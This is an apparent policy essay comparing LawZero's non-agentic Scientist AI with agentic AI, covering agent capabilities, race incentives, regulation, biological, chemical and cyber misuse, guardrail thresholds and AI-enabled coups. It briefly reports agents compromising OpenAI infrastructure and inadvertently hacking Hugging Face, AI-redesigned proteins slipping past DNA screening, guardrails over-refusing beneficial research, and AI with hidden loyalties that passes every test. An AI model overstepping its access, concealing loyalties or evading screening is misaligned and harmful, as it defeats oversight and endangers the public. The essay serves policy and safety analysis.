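DeepSeek spent much less on training its model to reason than on the earlier training, in which the model learned prediction from fixed data. This may mean that prediction supplies most of the intelligence, though inexpensive training can also add a lot of ability. Developers have since increased their spending on the later training. In 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as the initial training on text.

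Fixed data also can't contain the results of experiments that nobody has run. Bengio and colleagues answer that a system's predictions are enough to design good experiments, without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The standard method is to calculate each experiment's expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after seeing the result.

Suppose a drug fails in some patients, and doctors have two equally likely theories. Either these patients break the drug down too quickly, or their cells lack the protein it acts on. Choosing between them takes one bit of information. A blood test would come back positive 90% of the time under the first theory and 10% of the time under the second. Whatever the result, one theory would then have a 90% chance of being right, and the remaining uncertainty would be 0.47 bits, so the test provides 0.53 bits. A questionnaire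 with rates of 60% and 40% would provide only 0.03 bits.

The Predictor supplies the probabilities, ordinary code does the arithmetic, and a doctor decides whether to run the test, so no part of the system needs a preference about which theory is true.

But the calculation doesn't account for harm. Giving patients ten times the normal dose might separate the theories perfectly and gain a full bit, but kill some of the patients. Like the hospital's repair program, the code therefore needs a separate limit on harm. The calculation also doesn't measure how important a question is, and it ranks only the theories and experiments that somebody has thought of. In LawZero's design, the Explainer would have to propose them.

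Choosing experiments this way has worked on a small scale. In 2004, Ross King and colleagues reported in *Nature* on a "robot scientist" that studied the functions of yeast genes. It chose its experiments by a related calculation, the expected cost of narrowing its theories down to one. It did about as well as people, and its experiments cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest one and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The robot also carried out the experiments, but the calculation would have been the same if technicians had done so. Its theories all concerned one well-studied set of chemical reactions. LawZero has not yet published a test in which a general model has to invent theories as well as choose between them.

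### The same model with and without a loop

The most direct way to measure what agency adds is to test the same model with and without it. John Yang and colleagues did this in *SWE-agent* (2024), using 2,294 programming problems from real projects. When they gave GPT-4 Turbo some relevant files and asked it to fix the problem in a single answer, it solved 1.3% of the problems. With a wrapper that let it search the files, edit them and run tests, it solved 12.5%, at about 12 times the cost per problem.

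*Agentless*, a paper by Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues from the same year, suggests that something other than agency may explain that large gain. They put GPT-4o through a fixed sequence of steps: find the fault, write many possible repairs, test them and pick one. The model never chose the next step. It solved 32% of a smaller set of 300 problems, while the same model in Yang's wrapper solved 18%. In 2024, searching and testing mattered more than letting the model choose its own steps. Both comparisons predate most of the training that developers now give models for long tasks, so they probably understate how much a current model gains from this freedom.

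### What agents did in 2026

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the most impressive result so far. On September 1, the company set groups of agents to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize. About 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down. In these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. Another model then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it, in 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

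Nobody could have approved each step. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments, which would take a person more than 3,000 years to read full-time at 250 words a minute. But OpenAI's staff did steer the work. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from the other prize problems and showed them that solution. The staff also passed the most useful ideas between groups.

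OpenAI doesn't report a run in which the same model had as much computing power but couldn't choose its own steps, so the result doesn't show how much of the success came from agency. Mathematics is also where a non-agentic system should do best. Because a computer can check a proof, ordinary code could repeatedly query a Predictor for the next step most likely to lead to one. That search would have a goal, but only within mathematics. OpenAI's agents also had few affordances. They could run code and read a saved copy of the internet, and OpenAI kept them isolated.

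AI research is messier than proving theorems, and agents now do much of it too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures OpenAI published in November. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the rates even if the agents had not improved.

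People still supply much of the direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Agents did worst where success is hard to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

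Anthropic reports even higher figures for code. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic had put that figure at eight times for the second quarter, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Research at Anthropic surely didn't become more than five times faster between spring and summer, so the amount of code is a poor measure of research progress.

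METR offers a more useful estimate. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment.

Customers want agents as well. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual users of its Codex agent who aren't software developers has grown 137-fold since August 2025. In May 2026, more than 70% of users gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour. In September, Anthropic began merging its chat assistant with its office agent so that users can go from a question to a long task in one conversation (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Demand is still uneven, however. At business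 customers, staff who don't write code spend less than $75 a month each on average.

### The 2012 forecasts

Karnofsky's forecast that general AI would work as a tool by default held for a few years. From 2020 to 2024, the most general systems mostly answered questions, and people decided what to do with the answers. One participant in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credited him with foreseeing this. But in 2023 the same person thought Gwern was winning the debate, because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could, and the products of 2025 and 2026 confirmed that view.

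Gwern's forecast about earnings fits the record best, though people working with AI still contribute. AI research looks more like the middle years of advanced chess, when people still won games by choosing well among a program's suggestions. The forecast about intelligence is only partly confirmed, because general ability came first from predicting text and practice at tasks then improved it. Nobody has trained a non-agentic system at the same expense, so agentic and non-agentic approaches have never been compared on equal terms.

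Some early fears about agents look dated, but an agent that understands an instruction may still overstep it. Another participant in the 2023 discussion recalled the old example of an AI that floods a room because somebody told it to fill a cauldron, and argued that models like GPT-4 have too much common sense for that. In July 2026, however, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

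### What one developer loses by stopping

A developer that gives up agents loses customers and slows its own research. If METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup is right, and a company without AI assistance advances at the old rate, then after one year it is 0.9 years of its own work behind a company with that speedup (0.5 to 1.8 years using the confidence interval). The real gap would be smaller because the company could still use a non-agentic assistant, but nobody knows by how much. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically trade 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents.

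Even a company that fears a catastrophe may therefore build agents. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100 points. If both build agents, or neither does, each gets 50. If only one builds them, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each company that builds agents adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which either company would count as a loss of 500 points. One company's expected results are then:

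| | Rival builds agents | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds agents | 0 | 65 |
| Company abstains | −15 | 50 |

The company and its rival each do better by building agents, whatever the other does. So both build agents and end up with 0, when each could have had 50 if neither had built them.

The result depends on how dangerous the companies think agents are. If each company that built them added ten points to the risk instead of five, each would do better not to build them, whatever its rival did. Good evidence of danger could therefore end such a race without a law. With more companies, though, each one's restraint removes a smaller share of the total risk, so the evidence has to be stronger.

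In September 2026, OpenAI described how its agents were speeding up its research. Around the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. One would expect both from a company that would prefer everyone to slow down but doesn't want to do so alone.

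### Advice against other people's agents

If some developers build agents anyway, people with a Scientist AI could at least get honest advice from it. A guardrail wouldn't help much, because it checks only the agents it is installed on, and reckless operators won't install it.

Advice is most useful before an attack. A Predictor could read a hospital's software and estimate which parts would let an intruder in, and engineers could then repair them. But the engineers' time would soon limit how much they could repair. If the Predictor found 10,000 weaknesses across a country's hospitals and each took two hours to repair and test, the work would take one engineer 20,000 hours, or about ten years. An attacking agent needs only one weakness that the engineers haven't reached yet. A defender with its own agents could finish the repairs much sooner.

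During an attack, there may be no time to ask anyone. Simple code can handle some responses without an agent, such as cutting off any connection to which the Predictor assigns at least a 90% probability of being an intrusion. But an intelligent attacker can test such a rule and stay just below its threshold. To respond to a changing attack, isolate the right computers and keep the hospital running, the defender needs an agent that can plan and act as fast as the attacker.

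If giving up agents puts a developer most of a year behind, defenders will also be relying on advice from a model less capable than the agents they are trying to stop. An honest but weaker model can still be valuable when defenders have months to prepare, control the computers under attack and can share what they learn. It is much less useful against a new method of attack that works within minutes.

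Bengio and colleagues concede that defence may eventually require a safe agentic system. They hope Scientist AI would help researchers learn how to build one, which they consider less dangerous than giving that research to agents. LawZero's later plan for an agentic version follows from this, but its safety guarantee is unfinished. Until the guarantee is complete, a defender who needs an agent has to use the kind LawZero is trying to replace.

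### Restricting autonomy by rule

A law could change the incentives in the two-company example. If inspectors caught every violation, a penalty of more than 15 points for building agents would make abstaining the better choice. If they caught only one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 150 points, which is more than the whole market is worth. How well any such law works therefore depends on how easily inspectors can detect violations.

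In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants developers to build powerful tools instead, and he proposes limits that inspectors could measure. He would limit any one system to 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second in use. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Very few manufacturers make advanced chips, and they could design each chip to report its location and stop working unless its licence is renewed.

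The cap's main weakness is that it limits computing power rather than autonomy. A Scientist AI as large as the leading models might well exceed it, while a smaller, more efficient agent would be legal. The cap would also weaken over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁷-operation model in four years using 1/64 of the computing power. Aguirre's liability rule addresses autonomy, but a court would have to decide how autonomous a system was, and a user can change that by adding a short wrapper program.

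Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face would restrict autonomy directly. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) ranks systems on five levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to one that writes and runs its own code. The paper opposes building the highest level, arguing that the more control people hand over, the greater the risks to them. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people checked other sources before responding. An inspector could enforce such a rule by reading a product's wrapper and logs to see whether any code ran without approval.

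Developers crossed this line some time ago. Even mini-SWE-agent writes and runs its own commands, so a strict ban would cover the coding agents that software companies now use every day. A softer rule could allow them if a person approved each command, but a company could comply by paying someone to click "approve" without reading the commands. Inspectors would also find it much harder to check what a developer runs inside its own laboratory than what it sells.

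The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a narrower approach. Providers of AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring or border control, must design it so that people can oversee and stop it. In most of these cases the provider assesses its own compliance and keeps documents for the authorities to inspect. The rule applies to particular uses, so it does little about a general agent that a company uses for its own research, where a takeover might well begin.

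In 2026, the leading developers made proposals of their own. OpenAI wants the law to require companies, itself included, to publish their progress towards AI that improves itself. This would be fairly easy to enforce, but it would limit nothing, and companies have reasons to hide the most important details. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

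Anthropic has called for the world to have a way to pause AI development. Inspectors could check a pause by monitoring large data centres, where training uses a lot of electricity and many chips. But a pause that covers only agents, or only the most capable models, leaves the chips free for other work. This happened in August, when OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but OpenAI found that other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

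## How answers alone can help people cause mass harm

Even if every developer stopped building agents, some people would still want to kill large numbers of others. Most of them lack the expertise, and a system that only answers questions could supply it. The added danger depends on how much work remains once they have the answers.

### The steps of an attack

To carry out an attack with a biological or chemical weapon, somebody must want to do it, learn what would work, choose a design, obtain the ingredients and equipment, and then make and release the weapon. A non-agentic system has no intent, so it won't start an attack. It can supply knowledge and designs and give advice about the other steps, but people have to do the buying and the laboratory work.

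Here are invented chances of success for a person who already has the intent:

| Step | Alone | With perfect answers on knowledge and design | With an agent that also runs the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Design | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Materials | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Execution | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

The answers make this person 100 times as likely to succeed, but that is still only a 1% chance, compared with 10% with an agent. The middle column assumes that advice doesn't help with laboratory work. If advice about failed experiments raised the chance of successful execution from 5% to 25%, the whole attack would have a 5% chance of success, half the chance with an agent. How much protection comes from removing agency therefore depends on how far advice can replace practical skill.

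Practical difficulties have stopped well-funded groups before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. Its 1995 chemical attack on the crowded Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, but a better weapon could have killed far more.

### Poisons and viruses designed by AI

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed how easily a tool for designing drugs can be used to design weapons. Their model proposed new drugs and avoided molecules likely to be toxic. When they changed it to favor toxic molecules, it listed tens of thousands of candidate poisons within hours, some known and some new (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). Urbina's team didn't make any of them. Such a list is far from a weapon, because the predictions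 may be wrong and someone still has to make the molecule.

LawZero's Predictor would have the same dual use, however honest it was. An accurate toxicity estimate that helps a chemist avoid a molecule also helps a poisoner choose it.

AI can now design working viruses too. In 2025, Samuel King and colleagues used Evo, a model trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built the designs in a laboratory, and 16 worked. McPhillips (2026) reported in *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings* that the genomes differed from those of any known natural virus.

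The blogger eukaryote, who has studied such viruses, thinks "new" overstates the result. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares it to training a language model on many copies of one famous poem, then asking for a poem with the same opening lines. Chan and colleagues also cite work suggesting that the model succeeds only with designs close to existing viruses. They know of no published case in which AI designed a new human virus and experiments confirmed that it worked. Such a virus would need several difficult properties at once, including the ability to spread between people.

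Neither the drug model nor Evo was an agent, so these results apply directly to non-agentic AI.

A genetic design is harmless until someone makes the DNA, and most people order DNA from a company. Many of these companies use software to compare orders with a list of known dangerous sequences. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the software didn't reliably recognise them. They privately warned the people responsible for it, and revised versions of the software detected far more of the redesigned proteins.

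Screening is valuable because it works no matter which AI the customer used. In the United States it is still voluntary. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes a Senate bill, introduced in February, that would require companies to screen orders and verify their customers' identities. Analysts have warned that the bill relies too much on similarity to known sequences, the weakness Wittmann's team found. Checking a sequence's function instead would be better but harder.

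### Does advice help in the laboratory?

The best evidence on practical skill comes from an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to have both internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group was taught any laboratory technique.

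Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but chance could plausibly explain the gap (P = 0.059). The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

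This doesn't show that advice is useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They also provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain them. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

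*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models also often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Some novices therefore failed because the AI was wrong. That obstacle is shrinking, since models from 2026 did better on the same kind of question. A successful Scientist AI would shrink it further, because it would be accurate and would also report how likely its answers were to be right.

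Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest biological attacks require only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the 5% for execution in the table is too low for those attacks, and answers alone are more dangerous than the trial suggests.

AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test that required long written answers about viruses, where the AI group scored slightly lower. NTI also mentions a laboratory study in which people with AI completed more of the work, but it was too small to be conclusive.

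People with some university biology may be a greater concern than novices. Chan and colleagues suggest they could gain more from AI, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Trials with experts are harder to design, and GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* urges researchers to start piloting them now. It is also unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

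Agents are beginning to take over laboratory work. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran programs for robots and instruments, while people designed the experiments and did the bench work. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory, though NTI notes that such laboratories still handle only particular procedures. As these laboratories become more flexible, withholding agency from an AI gives more protection. A Predictor could estimate whether a robot's program would work, but a person or an agent would have to write and run it.

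### When the weapon is mathematics

In cryptography, much less work remains once someone has the answer. An attack on a code can fit on a page of mathematics, the only equipment needed is a computer, and carrying out the attack may only require running a program.

HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a browser check that it has reached the real website. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. The discovery cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from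 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended. Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK.

Agents found this attack. Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. They read published research, ran calculations and messaged each other. One copy dismissed the key idea too early, and another showed that it worked. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on organising the project.

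A non-agentic system might also have found the weakness in HAWK. Researchers had already proved that an attack was possible if someone could efficiently find a suitable symmetry, but they hadn't settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found. LawZero designed the Predictor to judge factual statements, including mathematical ones like this. If it had put the probability at 90%, a cryptographer would have known where to focus for the next month, even without being given the symmetry.

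It is hard to answer such a question well without searching for the symmetry. LawZero's Explainer could propose candidates, the Predictor could rate them, and ordinary code could test the highest-rated ones on a small version of HAWK. This search would have a goal, as a search for a proof does, but it could run on a computer with no internet connection, so restricting affordances would do little to prevent the discovery. Nobody has tested whether this method would do as well as agents that choose their own steps.

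CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, could provide such a test. According to The Hacker News (2026), five models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and 6 to 12 full-strength schemes in a harder group. Running the same models with and without the freedom to choose their own steps would show how much of this ability depends on agency.

Later findings were more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't explain how the models worked, but both now use agents for much of their research, so agents probably found these weaknesses too. The flaws are in the mathematics, so users have to replace the affected methods because a software update can't repair them.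 Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer methods by mid-2027 and say there is no immediate threat to the public.

The two companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Just knowing that a weakness exists helps an attacker, because it shows that a search is worth the effort. If a Predictor's guardrail blocked only questions about broken codes, its refusals would identify them. To prevent this, it would have to withhold answers about every widely used code, and security researchers would lose a valuable tool.

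To kill many people by breaking an encryption method, an attacker would still have to use the break against a critical system, such as the software that runs a power station. A broken method is also easier to recover from than an epidemic, because organisations can switch to another, although anyone who recorded old messages may be able to read them.

### Why cyberattacks need continuous action

Answers can supply parts of a cyberattack, such as the location of a flaw in a program and perhaps the code to exploit it. But someone who breaks into a hospital's network doesn't know in advance what is there, so they have to explore it and change their plan as they find things and as defenders respond. A person can carry out this continuous work, but more slowly than an agent.

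If an attack on one hospital takes 500 decisions, and a person following an AI's advice needs two minutes for each, the attack takes about 17 hours. Attacking 1,000 hospitals would take that person more than eight years of full-time work, while a thousand agents could do it in a day. Removing agency doesn't prevent the attack on a single hospital, but it greatly limits how many hospitals one person can attack before defenders learn what is happening.

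Removing agency also prevents attacks that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A model that could only answer questions could not have broken in.

In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports their concern that AI makes advanced hacking skills cheaper and easier to obtain. A non-agentic system would still make those skills cheaper, but the attacker would have to do the work.

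Some harmful programs, however, spread without a person or an AI directing them. In 2017, the WannaCry program infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. If an answering system wrote such a program, a person would only have to release it. But a fixed program can't change its approach when its attack is failing, as an agent might. A security researcher stopped most of WannaCry's spread within hours by registering a web address he found in its code.

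### Who decides what counts as harm?

LawZero's guardrail, which withheld the toxin answer in the earlier example, is meant to stop some of these uses. LawZero acknowledges that the Predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle but doesn't care about the principle. The designers therefore supply all the system's moral judgement when they list the harms and set the threshold.

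A guardrail that respects every plausible interpretation of a safety rule, as Bengio and colleagues propose, could block medical work. The rule "don't help anyone make a dangerous virus" could reasonably be interpreted to include a weakened virus for a vaccine, so the guardrail would refuse to help with the vaccine. A guardrail that followed only the most likely interpretation would help, but it might miss a real danger that the rule describes badly.

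There is no public standard for where designers should set the threshold. Experts told NTI that researchers had produced many tests of dangerous abilities without first agreeing how much risk is tolerable, so a government can't work out what to do from a test result. Until there is agreement, each company will choose its own threshold.

### Answers that add only a little

Many dangerous facts are already in textbooks, and refusing to repeat them protects nobody, so the guardrail compares the risk if the system answers with the risk if it stays silent. This comparison is harder when an answer would help only slightly, and the result depends heavily on how the designers word their description of the harm.

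Suppose ten million people ask a biology question in a year, and ten of them want to start an epidemic. Each of the ten has a 1% chance of succeeding without the answer and a 2% chance with it. If their attempts are independent, answering everyone raises the chance of at least one epidemic from about 10% to 18%.

The guardrail has no information about who is asking. If the designers define the harm as "this user starts an epidemic", the answer raises the risk from one in 100 million to two in 100 million. This doubles the odds, adding 0.69 to the log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 blocks the answer. If they define the harm as "somebody starts an epidemic this year", one more answer adds only about a ten-millionth to the log-odds. That is below the threshold, so the guardrail releases the answer, and it releases all the others for the same reason.

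The first definition is safer, but it denies the answer to 9,999,990 people who meant no harm. Checking users' identities wouldn't help much under LawZero's rule. If only one vetted scientist in a billion had bad intentions, the answer would still double the odds that the user asking starts an epidemic, so the guardrail would refuse. The designers could ignore any risk below an absolute limit, but they would then have to track how many such risks they had accepted.

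Companies already use vetting in this way. OpenAI offers a model specialised in biology only to approved organisations, and it initially limited its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Vetting works only if access controls keep everyone else out. NTI mentions reports that outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, though Anthropic had meant it only for selected partners.

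### What refusals cost

Researchers told NTI that the safeguards on current models often block beneficial work. This is hard to avoid because defenders and attackers need many of the same answers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists used AI to predict which mutations would help the virus evade immunity. These predictions helped them develop vaccines, but could also help someone trying to make the virus worse.

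Refusals can also leave a danger in place. If a guardrail had blocked the work on HAWK, the flaw would have remained, and an attacker might have found it after the method came into wide use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June and published in July. To allow this, a guardrail that only releases or withholds answers would need a further option, such as sending the answer first to people who can fix the problem.

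Developers sometimes try to avoid the need for refusals by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Evo's developers, for instance, left out viruses that infect humans when they trained its successor, Evo 2. Chan and colleagues conclude that such filtering is not enough on its own. Filtering would also conflict with LawZero's design, because the Predictor has to recognize that a recipe makes a deadly toxin in order to withhold it.

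### When the operator wants the harm

A guardrail protects the public from users, but not from the operator, who chooses the list of harms and the threshold and can switch the guardrail off. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do the same. Because the Predictor has no goals, it won't resist a malicious operator by deceiving them, delaying the work or reporting it to the police. A chat assistant trained to refuse might offer slightly more protection, but an operator who controls its training can remove the refusals.

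The remaining checks have to come from outside the AI system. A DNA company can refuse an order, a chemical supplier can ask for a licence, and a laboratory worker can report a suspicious project. These checks can stop a private group that depends on other people's goods and labour.

They are much weaker against a government with its own laboratories. Chan and colleagues expect AI to improve a state's abilities by a smaller proportion than a novice's, because the state already employs experts. But a small improvement could matter more for the state, since it also has the equipment and staff to use it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons but has no inspectors to enforce the ban.

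## How a small group could use non-agentic AI to seize or keep power

Seizing a country usually takes the cooperation of thousands of people. Soldiers have to occupy the right buildings, officials have to carry out the new orders, and everyone else has to decide that resistance is hopeless. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI more capable than the best human experts could let a few people, or even one, seize power without that cooperation. Its main concern is plots by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

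A small group could use AI to seize or keep power in three ways. A leader could replace staff with AI that obeys only the leader, someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI that others rely on, or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves. All three are harder if the AI can only answer questions, but some much more than others.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Even dictators need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

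Forethought fears that AI staff and robot soldiers would remove this check. In one of its scenarios, an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

A non-agentic system can't replace a soldier or a tax inspector. It can help to draft an order and estimate whether the order will work, but a person still has to carry it out, and that person can refuse, delay or call a journalist. This chance to resist is probably the largest protection that non-agentic AI offers against a coup. Forethought describes four routes to a coup that use military AI, all of which require machines that act: robots with a flawed chain of command, robots with a hidden loyalty, robots that plotters hack, and a robot army that plotters build in secret. The protection lasts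 only as long as armies and governments don't use agents, and an insider could undo it with a wrapper that turns the system into an agent.

Refusal also protects less if plotters can choose their people well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is only 8%. If a Predictor with access to personnel files helps the plotters find 50 people who each have a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that the plot stays secret rises to 61%. If better planning also cuts the number of people from 50 to 10, it rises to 90%. So honest answers about who is likely to talk could remove most of the protection, even though humans still do every job. Nobody has shown that AI can predict betrayal this well.

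Plotters also don't need a whole army. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough when they could stop others from intervening. Knowing which battalions to approach may be more useful to such plotters than having robots.

### How many people does surveillance need?

Keeping power can take more people than seizing it, because somebody has to watch the population. In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of about 16 million. Much of the work was reading, listening and filing, which an AI that only answers questions could do.

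Suppose 10 million people each send 50 messages a day. If a clerk can skim 5,000 messages a day, reading them all takes 100,000 clerks. If a model reads them first and passes on one in 10,000, ten clerks are enough.

A government still needs police to make arrests, but good AI forecasts reduce the number it needs. Clearing 100,000 protesters from a square might take 10,000 officers, and some of them might refuse. If a forecast identifies the protest's 100 organisers, 500 officers in teams of five could arrest them the night before. Each team would see only one unremarkable arrest, so its officers would be less likely to refuse.

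Forethought also points out that governments have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. With AI to do the analysis, a government could search every opponent's tax returns for mistakes, then prosecute only opponents.

Governments already use AI for parts of this work. According to *The Party’s AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), China's Communist Party uses language models and other AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent in advance. Yeung's CNN article *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* reports that the uses include predicting public demonstrations and monitoring prisoners' moods. China also exports such tools, according to CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview with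 an ASPI analyst.

Democracies have the technology too. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies can probably use AI to map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets. This is uncertain because the agencies work almost entirely in secret, and Britain exempts its own from many of the rules on AI. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) says that companies such as Palantir combine personal data for the US federal government, including precise locations that help police to track people at protests. Epstein works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, which campaigns against this surveillance. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes how agencies can unmask an anonymous social media account with data they buy legally. Using the account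 even once to log in to a delivery service may be enough to reveal the owner's name and perhaps their home address.

This evidence shows what governments do more clearly than how well it works. It doesn't establish how many staff AI has replaced or how often a predicted protest would have happened. But sorting messages, matching accounts and forecasting protests don't require a system with its own goals, so making AI non-agentic does almost nothing to prevent its use for surveillance.

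### Loyalty hidden in the prior or the data

An AI system with a secret loyalty would pass every test and serve its institution until the person it was secretly loyal to needed it. Forethought worries most about the head of an AI company that has replaced its engineers with obedient AI. The head could order these AI workers to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would build it into the generation after that. The army could eventually buy one of these systems without knowing about the loyalty.

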